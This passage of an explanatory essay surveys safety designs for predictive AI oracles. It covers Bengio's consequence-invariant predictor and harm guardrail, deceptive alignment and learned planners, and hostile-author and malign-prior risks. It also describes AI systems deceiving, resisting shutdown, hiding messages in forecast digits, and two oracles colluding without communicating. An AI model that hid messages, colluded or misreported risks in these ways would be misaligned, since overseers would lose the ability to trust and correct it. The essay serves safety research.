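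The average also provides a consistency check like those in the previous section. If Q gives 0.9 when asked directly and 0.69 through the intermediate statement, training can penalise the mismatch before anyone knows the trial's outcome. A reader can also inspect the intermediate statements.

Fornasiere and colleagues think the component that proposes statements can be creative and even misleading, because Q judges everything it proposes. They compare the arrangement to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier. The analogy is loose because a proof checker such as the Lean kernel follows a short list of fixed rules, whereas Q is a large neural network that might wrongly accept a clever argument.

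### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the system's deployed answers bring about. This forbids several ordinary practices:

- rewarding an answer because people liked its results
- feeding the outcomes of published answers back into the training run that is still shaping the model
- choosing among saved versions of the model by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be.

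It also forbids well-meant rewards, such as a bonus for answers that prevent accidents, because they would train a model to choose answers for their effects. Q may still learn to predict effects, and it may train on questions that were resolved long ago, since no forecast can change their outcomes.

Outcomes that followed Q's published answers may enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations. The rule would be hard to keep here over several generations of models, because a company would naturally drop a design whose published forecasts had done badly. In Krueger's experiments, such repeated selection was the most common cause of models learning to change their surroundings.

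The formal definition uses a relabelling that swaps possible futures that are equally likely under the starting probabilities and leaves the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If Q publishes any probability between ¼ and ¾ that the marker will move right, the marker moves right with exactly that probability, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to position 10 could therefore forecast that the marker would probably move right whenever it was below 10 and left whenever it was above, and an audit of the predictor's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

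Swapping left and right produces an equally likely set of futures. So a predictor with the required symmetry that leans right at position 5 must lean left by the same amount at position −5, which moves the marker away from 10. It therefore can't steer towards 10 from both positions, though it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. In a second version of the example, the positions form a circle and the marker starts at a random one. Shifting the marker around the circle then also produces an equally likely set of futures, so a predictor that treats all those shifts alike can't steer towards any particular position.

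Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained network almost certainly doesn't, because its errors will be lopsided, so they require the symmetry only of the training process. An earlier version of their introduction described a predictor that "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, which the July version changed to "is given no stake". The new wording is more accurate, because a developer can withhold every reward for steering outcomes and the model may still acquire a goal by accident.

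### Predicting the effects of its own answers

Suppose investors will read Q's answer to "Will the company finish its next trial by the end of 2028?" and will pay for the trial only if they expect it to finish. A counterfactual oracle would forecast what happens if nobody reads the answer. Q instead learns to estimate how likely the company is to finish if the published answer is 0.1, if it is 0.2, and so on.

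Each of these questions describes an intervention, in which somebody sets the published number. A forecast is normally also evidence, so if a reliable system has published 0.9, the trial is probably already going well. But a 0.9 that somebody set by hand is not evidence about the trial so far, and it can change only what happens next. Q must therefore adjust its estimates of the future without changing its estimates of the past.

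The answers trace out the reaction function *f* from the earlier sections. The scaffold around Q then looks for a number *q* with *f*(*q*) = *q*. Suppose it finds two, 0.2 and 0.8. Q has estimated the consequences of each, but its training did not reward it for preferring either. The scaffold chooses between them, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit.

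In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a criterion that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. The July paper also allows picking the answer with the lower predicted chance of a specified harm. If that harm is liver damage among the trial's patients, the rule may well favour 0.2, the forecast that helps stop the trial, because it ignores the patients the drug might have saved.

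Heitzig would replace the audited choice with his fixed rule for reporting a set of probabilities. His rule makes it harder for anyone to push the answer in a preferred direction, but a set that stretches from 0.2 to 0.8 would leave the investors to decide which forecast comes true. With an audited rule, people can at least see who made the choice and argue about the reasons.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, and the scaffold may then publish the one that comes closest. In the flood example, if the forecast is just under 0.5, the council leaves the levee low and the risk is 0.8, an error of about 0.3. If the forecast is exactly 0.5, the council raises the levee and the risk is 0.1, an error of 0.4. Choosing the smallest error would therefore leave the town likely to flood. A criterion that also penalized floods could select 0.5 instead, which is a good reason to examine the criteria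 before relying on them.

All of this depends on Q's estimates for answers that the scaffold never publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such estimates an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial cases in which a published prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data. This should teach Q the general idea, but not how investors behave.

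### A guardrail that asks about harm

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it queries Q for the probability of a specified harm if people get this answer and the probability if they get none. It converts both to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and returns no prediction if releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold α or more.

Suppose α is 0.1, and the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 1.2% with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.18, so the scaffold withholds the answer. When risks are small, log-odds mostly track proportional changes, so the threshold allows a much smaller increase in probability for rare harms than for common ones. An answer that doubles a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 0.69, and the scaffold blocks it. An answer that raises a risk from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08 and gets through, although the increase in probability is 200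 times as large.

The comparison also assumes that not answering is the cautious choice. This is reasonable when someone asks how to synthesise a toxin, but not when a nurse asks about the antidote. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases like the nurse's need a separate analysis.

People describe the harm in ordinary language. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio presented this as the main advantage over approaches that aim for full proofs of safety, which need a formula for harm that nobody knows how to write. If a description has two plausible readings, Q averages over them. An action with a 0.1% chance of harm on one reading and 5% on the other gets about 2.6% if both readings are equally likely, so a threshold below that will block it.

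The 2024 work on Bayesian oracles was more pessimistic. It limited risk according to the most cautious hypothesis that was still plausible given the data. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 0.9 puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, and a rival theory with the remaining 0.1 puts it at 30%. The average is about 3%, whereas a guardrail based on the more cautious theory would use 30%. This protects people if the unlikely theory is right, but it would also block many harmless actions. The 2026 guardrail uses the average and relies on a low risk threshold for caution.

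LawZero intends to use Q first to screen the actions of other AI systems, by asking it the same questions. Bengio says today's monitors are either small classifiers, which may be too weak to understand what a clever agent is doing, or full language models, which are strong enough but may have hidden aims and let bad actions through. An honest predictor would avoid the problem of hidden aims, but it would still make mistakes, and an agent trained against it could learn to find them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest of this sort is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect.

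### The safety bound

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a fixed limit, over the whole period of use, compared with never answering anything. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

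Both factors compare predictors of similar quality. The training loss measures how far Q is from the posterior, and a loss band is a group of possible predictors with nearly the same loss.

- **R_shell** describes networks before any training, when their settings are random. In each loss band, some fraction of these networks would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

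Suppose 90% of training runs end in a band where 2 in a million random networks are dangerous, and the other 10% end in a band where 5 in a million are. Suppose also that training can at most triple either fraction. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.9 in a million. The theorem simplifies this by treating every run as if it ended in the worst band. If no band is worse than 5 in a million, the bound is 3 × 5 = 15 in a million.

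That is essentially the whole proof, so the theorem is reassuring only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If R_shell stays the same but C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Q screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and Q would have to wrongly rate all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 1 predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

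The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and that would be a bad assumption. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so one flaw can produce thousands of similar mistakes. If 1% of predictors had a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, 1% might misjudge all 10,000 replies. The true fraction could lie anywhere between this 1% and the fraction under independence, and how useful the bound is depends on where it lies.

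An appendix gives a geometric version of the same argument. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question, and assumes the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. With a million dimensions, of which 100 matter for the harm, those 100 would on average account for 0.01% of the squared error. The chance that they account for as much as 1% is less than 1 in 10⁷⁸⁰⁰. The calculation is right for random arrows, but Bengio and colleagues warn that such large shares can stop being rare if a network's errors tend to line up with the questions about harm.

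A low loss doesn't rule out danger, because the loss is an average. If a million questions about harm make up a tenth of the training weight, 20 badly wrong answers account for only two millionths of the total. The design reserves a minimum share of training for questions about harm, which helps, but a predictor with excellent overall accuracy could still get the few questions that matter wrong.

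Bengio explained the guarantee to 80,000 Hours by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network, and answered "Not much, right?" A typical random network is harmless because it is incompetent, but the theorem compares a trained predictor with random networks that happen to be *equally accurate*. Hardly any random network gets a low loss, and one that did would have to be very capable. The July paper does note that dangerous predictors must be rare at every level of loss, which is a much stronger claim than that they are rare among random networks in general. The stronger claim is also hard to test, because a developer could generate random networks for a lifetime without finding one as accurate as a trained model.

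C_bad should be small if nothing in training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious such bias, a direct reward for steering events, but accidental biases remain. For example, if networks that model people crudely learn faster and also underrate harm to people, training could favour them without any signal about harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether features that influence training, such as the size of its updates, also predict which networks are dangerous. Adding random noise to training might weaken these links, though nobody has yet worked out by how much.

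A simpler result applies in the limit of unlimited computing, even if C_bad is not small. If Q converges on the posterior, and the posterior's own guarded answers are safe, then Q's guarded answers become safe as well. This result does not depend on either factor, but it gives no protection before that limit, which no real system will reach.

### Proof, assumption and scope

| Part of the case | Standing |
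|---|---|
| The exact posterior doesn't favour one of several futures that the starting probabilities treat alike | Proved within the mathematical model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if training enriches dangerous predictors by only a limited factor |
| R_shell is small | Supported by geometric arguments, with no proof for any particular harm |
| C_bad is small | Supported by the absence of a reward for steering |
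| Questions in factual form keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with tests proposed |
| The guardrail would be adequate if Q matched the posterior exactly | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |
| Software can rewrite the training text correctly | Stated as a requirement |

The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases simply added, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%, even though each increase was well below a threshold of 0.1. A designer could set a limit on the total risk and use it up gradually, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

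What counts as dangerous also depends on the posterior. If the data contain no sign that a certain kind of advice is harmful, the posterior won't reflect the hazard, and a predictor that gives the advice isn't dangerous by the theorem's definition. Better training can't fix this, because it only brings Q closer to the same mistaken posterior.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The paper itself excludes a number of risks:

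- people who deliberately use honest predictions to do harm
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing
- starting probabilities or data that somebody has rigged so that the posterior itself leads to harm
- questions designed to trick the system, although rewriting untrusted text as "somebody said…" should make it harder to smuggle in instructions
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor
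- several predictors that affect one another.

To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the full system. They think a public version might be safe if users could ask only for facts and couldn't ask what an agent would do. Without the second restriction, a user could ask what an expert chemist in their position would do next to make an illegal drug. That restriction would also block many harmless questions, such as what a competitor or a central bank is likely to do.

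### Criticism and replies

Critics had asked whether a predictor would remain one. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which of many actions is most likely to achieve his goal and carrying out the best one. When 80,000 Hours put this to Bengio, he agreed and said that building such an agent is the next step in his programme. To stop its plans from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes, he would use one network for both planning and estimating harm, and train the planning part to avoid cases where the harm estimates are unreliable. He expects the same kind of mathematics to apply, but the July theorem doesn't cover that design. An agent needs more protection than a predictor because it searches for actions that work, including actions that work only because Q's estimates of them are wrong.

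*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the proposal doesn't fully address the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that the idea of an AI that can't model itself but can still predict the world is philosophically difficult. The July design avoids this philosophical difficulty at least in part, because Q explicitly represents its own published answers and their effects. The complaint about the consequences of success is harder to answer within a paper that leaves agents and misuse out of its scope.

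Bengio and colleagues raise another objection themselves: accuracy is also a goal, so a capable enough system might seek computing power or resist shutdown in order to predict better. They reply that training never rewards a predictor for doing either, and that a network that had acquired a hidden goal anyway would have to misreport risks in a coordinated way to act on it. This reply therefore depends on the bound and on the claim that such networks are rare. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the intermediate statements only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

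The July paper contains no experiments, but it describes one that could prove it wrong. Researchers would train many predictors, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. If they found many, R_shell would not be small. If they found none, the fraction of dangerous predictors could still be far too high to be safe, because a search of a few hundred networks would almost certainly miss a danger present in one in a million.

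The theorem probably won't apply to the first working systems. The theory requires a network trained from random settings, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his nonprofit can't afford to train one at the size of today's leading models. It plans to show results with smaller models or by fine-tuning existing ones. He said that "probably the math doesn't apply" to these early versions, but he expected them to be useful as guardrails. A fine-tuned model would start with whatever it had learned by imitating people, so the argument from random networks would give no reason to expect hidden goals to be rare in it. Comparing it with the original model could still show whether contextualized data and the new training objective make answers more honest without making them less accurate.

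## Hidden goals in the predictor and hostile sources in what it predicts

A predictor can score very well under a proper scoring rule, on questions whose outcomes it could not influence, and still be dangerous in two ways. It might have goals of its own and predict well only while that serves them. Or it might have no goals and accurately predict something harmful, such as the text a hostile AI would write. Making the predictor honest would remove the first danger but not the second, because an honest predictor can still output a hostile AI's text.

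### How training could produce a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. The definition depends on how a system works internally, not on its effects. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the engineer who designed it did the searching.

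Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that reduce the loss. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, with an objective that nobody specified. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both goals earn full reward in these mazes, but they lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a capable system with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. Such a forecaster would report accurate probabilities throughout training and misreport later, when a false forecast would advance its objective.

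The argument that training may favour internal search depends on how varied the tasks are. The work of finding a good strategy is measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining strategies. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and building a search into the network uses 500 of them but adds 10 bits to every problem the network works on.

- With 10 kinds of problem, each needing its own strategy, training can give each one 100 bits of tailored rules. Building the search leaves 50 for each, plus the 10 from searching, so tailored rules win by 100 to 60.
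- With 1,000 kinds of problem, tailored rules get 1 bit each. The search gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

In general, each of *N* kinds of problem gets (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* bits, where *P* is the total supply, *x* is the number of bits the search adds and *f*(*x*) is the number used to build it. The search matters more as *N* grows. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but they also give reasons that don't depend on it. Training tends to produce compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. To predict people, a network may also need something like their own planning, and it could then use that machinery for other purposes.

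Some design choices make training less likely to produce a planner. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model trained on it doesn't need to plan, and a penalty on slow calculation favours ready-made rules over search. A model that forecasts only hospital admissions should therefore be less likely to contain a general planner than one that forecasts everything. But the 2019 paper offers theory rather than experiments, and it says the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood.

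### Whether the best predictor has to plan

No predictor can simulate the whole world in detail, so a good one has to choose which parts to use its computing time on. Making these choices is already a kind of planning. A system that has learned to use whatever helps it predict may, once it is capable enough, also use things outside itself. LessWrong's entry on oracle AI describes an extreme case, in which an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer one question better.

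Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that a competent predictor probably has to plan its own internal work. They don't think this planning must extend to the rest of the world, but they think it is very hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it draws the line between itself and the world in the right place. They also point out that a predictor might search for an algorithm to solve some sub-problem, find a misaligned one and run it. An aligned agent would try to avoid this because the result would be bad, but a pure predictor would have no reason to.

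The main reply to the worry about hidden goals is that developers fit predictors to past data and don't give them the job of making their predictions come true. As in Dai's earlier argument, training weakens a planner that gives up accuracy to influence events, but not one that predicts accurately until deployment. But before training could produce a planner that always distinguishes training from deployment, it would probably produce some that sometimes mistake training for deployment, attempt a manipulation that can't succeed, and lose accuracy.

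That reply isn't conclusive, because a planner might become able to recognise training at about the same time as it first thinks of manipulating anyone. But training won't necessarily find a deceptive planner just because one would score well. A network that predicted perfectly in training and produced only error messages afterwards would score just as well, and nobody expects training to produce one.

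The likelihood of a hidden planner depends on which kinds of network are easiest for training to find, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that avoiding one is easier for prediction than for any other goal they know of. If a network already has a good model of the world, adding the goal "satisfy human preferences" would take much more detail, so a deceptive network with a simpler goal might be easier to find. Adding "predict the next word" takes very little, so a deceptive network would be little or no simpler. Next-word prediction also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and at first it gives a network little reason to learn about its own situation.

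They are less confident about models that developers train further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training strengthens the kinds they like. They consider it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, which now predicts what a very helpful person would write. Alternatively, gradient descent might keep the planning machinery the network used to predict people, discard the rest, and leave an agent that seeks high ratings. Mixing ordinary prediction into the later training should help prevent this, because the network then still needs its full ability to predict.

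The forecasters described earlier, which developers train by reinforcement on resolved questions, fall somewhere in between. Developers reward them for accuracy rather than approval, so training gives them no incentive to please anyone. But training also strengthens whatever reasoning preceded the good scores, which could include planning.

### Goal-directed behaviour in trained models

Bengio and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 in which AI models deceived people, acted to preserve themselves, changed their behaviour when they noticed they were being tested, or resisted shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. They blame both stages of the models' training, first imitating text and then pleasing evaluators.

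Those studies mostly used models that had been through both stages. They are good evidence that a system that began as a next-word predictor can come to behave as if it had goals, but they don't show how much of this comes from prediction alone. To find out, researchers could make three copies of one pre-trained model, leave the first unchanged, train the second by reinforcement on forecast accuracy, and train the third on human approval. They would then give all three the same opportunities to mislead a user or avoid shutdown.

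The untouched copy would be the hardest to interpret. If it is given a story about an AI facing shutdown and continues with the AI's escape, it may just be predicting how such stories go. Researchers could rewrite the story around a clerk facing dismissal, or an AI that welcomes shutdown, and see whether the behaviour changes with the character. If it does, the model is probably predicting the character. That would be reassuring about hidden goals, but people would still have to decide which characters to ask it to predict.

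### Asking for a better paper

*Conditioning Predictive Models* is mainly about a system that only predicts. A language model learns from text collected mostly from the internet, and Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection process to a camera pointed at the world. Given some text, the model predicts what would come next if that text appeared in the collection. For example, given the title page of a brilliant paper, it predicts the rest of the paper.

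A predictor asked for a research paper has to infer who wrote it. The record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from two great human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve at research, asking for an exceptionally good paper will increasingly mean asking the predictor what an AI would write, and that AI may be misaligned.

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how fast this can happen. Suppose someone asks for a research paper dated two years from now. The predictor estimates that people write 999 of every 1,000 such papers and a misaligned AI writes the other one. The AI succeeds nine times in ten at making its paper look as good as requested.

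| What the request specifies | Chance that a human paper fits | Chance that the AI's paper fits | Probability that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful result | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 0.9% |
| A major advance | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 47% |
| A full solution to a famous problem | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 10 | 99% |

For the major advance, the AI's share is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and the human share is 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the probability that the AI wrote the paper is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.000999), or about 0.47. The numbers are invented, and a well-behaved AI author would reduce the danger. But raising the standard always makes it more probable that the AI wrote the paper if the AI can meet the higher standard more easily than people can.

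The AI's paper only has to look as though it contains a real solution. The predictor also needn't have seen a misaligned AI or be superhuman itself. It only has to understand that such systems could exist and guess what one would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who tries his best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would. It would be unwise to trust his paper, even though he is only human.

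They found a mild sign of this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote an essay on the future of AI and then credited it to "an AI writer". When the credit line came before the essay, the model named the author as Sophia instead. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model, which may have taught it to call itself an AI, so the example is suggestive at best.

### Making a human author more likely

Most of the remedies involve describing a world in which a human author is more plausible. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, for example, giving the predictor news reports of a disaster that destroys chip factories, or of a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Because no new AI systems would be on the way in such a world, the predictor should attribute later papers to people.

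This fails if the predictor assigns some probability to a powerful misaligned AI already existing, because such an AI could fake the news reports. Suppose it assigns that a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a real disaster a probability of 1 in 100. The probability that the disaster happens and people then produce the major advance is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. If a hidden AI would fake the reports and write the paper nine times in ten, the probability that one exists and does so is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. The probability that the AI wrote the paper is then 90%, up from 47%, because the disaster was so unlikely. So there is a limit to how improbable a request can safely be, and it depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns rather than the asker's.

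Developers could lower the probability of a hidden AI by training only on old text, from a time when nobody could have built one, but they would lose a lot of useful data. If they kept the newer text and asked about a different past, such as a nuclear war in 2020, the newer text would show that no such war happened, and the model might treat the request as fiction. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the data. But a single AI document they missed would contradict the pattern that AI never writes anything, and a capable AI could also persuade people to write text that served its goals.

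Hubinger and colleagues also suggest describing a world in which the major laboratories build AI by a safer method, so that if an AI wrote the predicted text, it would at least be more likely to be aligned. This requires the asker to know which method is safer. The researchers don't think anyone knows this well enough to rely on it, so they treat the idea as a backstop.

Smaller requests are safer, so people could split a large project into parts and ask for each part separately. They would avoid feeding one answer into the next request, since a year's research that appears overnight looks even more suspicious. But the risks add up over many requests. If each paper has a 0.9% chance of being hostile, the asker should expect about one hostile paper in every 111, unless the predictor is certain either way, in which case all the papers are safe or none are. Asking the model how to ask safely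 is also a smaller request than asking it to solve alignment, but the asker still needs some reason to think that a human wrote the advice.

Their last suggestion is to ask for no more than the model can deliver. Developers could make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because further ambition would only add risk. They accept that the whole approach stops working once people want results beyond anything a group of humans could produce. Below that level it may still be very useful, and they hope it could help align the more capable systems that follow.

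The remedies also share a weakness. Predicting the real future is fairly safe if misaligned AI is unlikely to arise in it, but more dangerous if misaligned AI is likely, which is also when people need the help more.

### Hostile hypotheses in an ideal predictor

A predictor might also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a model that treats its data as the output of particular websites and sensors and one that considers every process that could have produced the same data. The second kind has to allow for simulators who might suddenly change what happens next.

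Paul Christiano raised this problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer could run in full. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the method considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It discards programs whose output contradicts the data and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

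1. Some short programs describe entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of them. The program doesn't have to describe the life, only the laws and the starting conditions.
2. The inhabitants may want to influence other universes, including any where people base important decisions on this method of prediction.
3. They simulate those universes and reproduce the predictor's data exactly until an important decision, when they change what happens.
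4. The predictor can't rule out that its data come from one of these simulations, so its forecast gives some weight to whatever the simulators choose.

This matters only if the simulators' program is not much longer than the true one. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains why it might not be much longer. The true program has to specify where in the universe the data come from, and most places are dust clouds or the insides of stars. Simulators are interested only in decision-makers, so their program can leave out much of that information. If it is 3 bits longer than the true program, it has one eighth of the weight and a probability of 1 in 9. If it is 20 bits longer, the probability is about one in a million. Dai adds that a civilisation could run a trillion simulations, whose combined weight would make up for about 40 extra bits.

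Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong. He now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but guesses that the method "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life early and contain enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care strongly about places they could never visit. Each important decision that passes without interference is also evidence against the theory that simulators are about to interfere.

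A commenter replied to Wyeth that a version limited to programs of a certain length and running time would still have a guarantee that its total error can't exceed that of any efficient program by more than that program's length in bits. Another commenter objected that the guarantee doesn't control when the errors happen. If the limit is 500 bits, the predictor could give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to what actually happens about fifty times, since each such mistake adds about 10 bits of error. A hostile program could predict perfectly for years and then make its one error on a decision that mattered.

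*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of prediction where such an error would be hard to catch. A person will spend a year in a sealed room thinking about a problem, then enter some conclusions into a machine. The predictor's users want the conclusions now, so they may act on the forecast long before anyone can check it.

Present-day forecasting models give little reason to worry about this. A trained network has limited capacity, and the idea that it is in a simulation doesn't improve its training score, so it may never represent that idea. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a future model that searches very generally for explanations of its data. They don't think careful wording of requests can fix the problem, because whatever a request describes could also appear in a simulation. They want tools that show how the model represents the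 source of its data.

### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

The counterfactual oracle is supposed to gain nothing from a manipulative message, because its reward counts only when nobody reads its answer. Stuart Armstrong, who helped design it, noticed that this protection can fail with two such oracles, because people are probably reading one oracle's answer when the other's is hidden.

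Suppose each oracle has a 1% erasure rate and earns 0.80 on average for an honest answer that gets graded. Either oracle could hide a message in the last digits of its forecast, meant to bring about a hostile AI that would give the *other* oracle the maximum reward of 1. Hiding the message reduces the forecast's accuracy by 0.01, and the plot succeeds one time in ten when people read the forecast.

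- If both answer honestly, each expects 0.80 when graded.
- If both hide messages, each expects 0.099 × 1 + 0.901 × 0.79, or about 0.81.
- If only one hides a message, that oracle expects 0.79 and the honest one expects about 0.82.

An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes will stay honest, because its message can only help the other oracle. But an oracle that treats its choice as evidence of what similar oracles choose would compare 0.81 with 0.80 and hide the message. The two oracles would then cooperate without communicating with each other. Oracles limited to short answers could combine pieces of a message in the same way.

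Building only one oracle doesn't completely solve this, since it may not know that it is the only one. The plot has to succeed before the forecast is graded, so a forecast of tomorrow's weather offers much less opportunity than one of next year's profits. Armstrong doesn't claim that oracles would automatically behave like this. Whether they would depends on how they reason and what precautions people take, and ordinary training on resolved questions wouldn't reward such a plot.

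Two oracles could also let a hostile program take control without either intending it. Suppose one forecasts share prices and the other forecasts crop yields, each by working out what would happen if it gave no answer itself. Each forecast then has to include the effects of the other oracle's answer. One consistent pair of answers could encode the same hostile program in both sets of numbers, and that program would then take control and make both forecasts come true.

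The obvious fix is to have each oracle forecast a world in which every oracle's answer is blank, so each must recognise all the others. Hubinger and colleagues want the predicted world to contain no powerful AI at all, because other systems may predict what an oracle would have answered even when nobody reads the answer. But such a world becomes less plausible as AI spreads. Even a request that assumes an erasure has this problem, because the predictor may suspect that a deceptive AI tampered with the random device.

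### How much room an answer leaves

The form of the answer limits how much harm either failure can do. A planted message needs space, which can be measured in bits.

| Output | Room for a planted message | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict that a proof passed | 1 bit | Whether the theorem follows, by running the kernel |
| A probability to the nearest 1% | Under 7 bits | The score, once the outcome is known |
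| A full formal proof | Often thousands of bits | Whether the theorem follows |
| A 5,000-word research paper | At least 500 bits, if one word in ten has an equally good synonym | Whatever its readers can judge for themselves |

The paper can also mislead its readers openly, with a persuasive argument or a flawed design, and that is probably the greater danger. Rounding a forecast removes most of the room for a hidden message, with little loss of useful detail. A profit of up to a billion pounds has room for about 30 bits when given to the nearest pound, but fewer than 7 when rounded to the nearest ten million. Even with short answers, though, a hundred probabilities together have room for more than 600 bits.

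Simple forecasts also avoid most of the trouble with hostile authors. Asking what share of a trial's patients will be alive on a certain date doesn't specify an impressive result, so it doesn't raise the probability the predictor assigns to an AI being involved. That protection weakens if the question includes an astonishing condition, such as a 90% fall in cancer deaths next year.

A short answer gives less protection against a predictor with hidden goals, because one false number can be enough to start a bank run. A checked proof is safer in this respect, but Hubinger and colleagues still expect little from proofs as a general remedy. People can't formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and the checking process may have weaknesses, especially if anyone reads the output. A user who needs only the theorem can reduce that last risk by not reading the proof.

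## What limited oracles can do, and whether they stay limited

Short, checkable answers leave little room for hidden messages, but they exclude much of what people want from a very capable AI. Armstrong held his 2019 contest partly to find out how much useful work oracles can still do within these limits. *Contest* offered $350 for the best question for each of his two oracle designs, and $300 more for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

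### Predicting what people would have done

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best questions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracle questions. One entry of this kind asks the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program compares the oracle's hidden predictions with the posts that readers voted highest. When there is no erasure, researchers get the predicted posts early. This could speed up their work, but it probably wouldn't produce ideas far beyond their abilities, because the best prediction is whatever they would have written.

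In another entry, the asker commits to waiting a week after an erasure and then writing the most useful message she can to her past self. She asks the oracle to predict that message, which might contain scientific results or the location of a disaster.

The same entry warns against using this method to see further ahead. If the asker consults the oracle again during that week, her message can contain a prediction from the following week, which can contain one from the week after that. A hostile AI that appeared anywhere along the chain could write the message that reaches the present. A partial remedy from the discussion is that, after an erasure, nobody uses an oracle again until the forecast period has ended. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI could still send a message back one step, and everyone with an oracle would have to follow the rule.

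### Choosing a research project

The low-bandwidth oracle suits choices from a list. Suppose a foundation has 20 research proposals and can't tell which is best.

1. The oracle names one of the 20 projects.
2. The foundation funds that project and one of the other 19, which it draws at random.
3. A year later, a panel marks both out of 100 without knowing which one the oracle picked.
4. The oracle receives a reward based on the two marks, and the episode ends.

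Comparing two projects also adjusts for good and bad years, because a good year for the whole field raises both marks and leaves the difference between them about the same.

The reward rule affects which project the oracle names. Suppose the panel would give 40 marks to each of 18 ordinary projects and 55 to a steady one. The last project is equally likely to get 100 or 20, so it averages 60.

- Armstrong and O'Rourke reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. The gamble beats the random project by about 19 marks on average and the steady project by about 14, so the oracle names the gamble.
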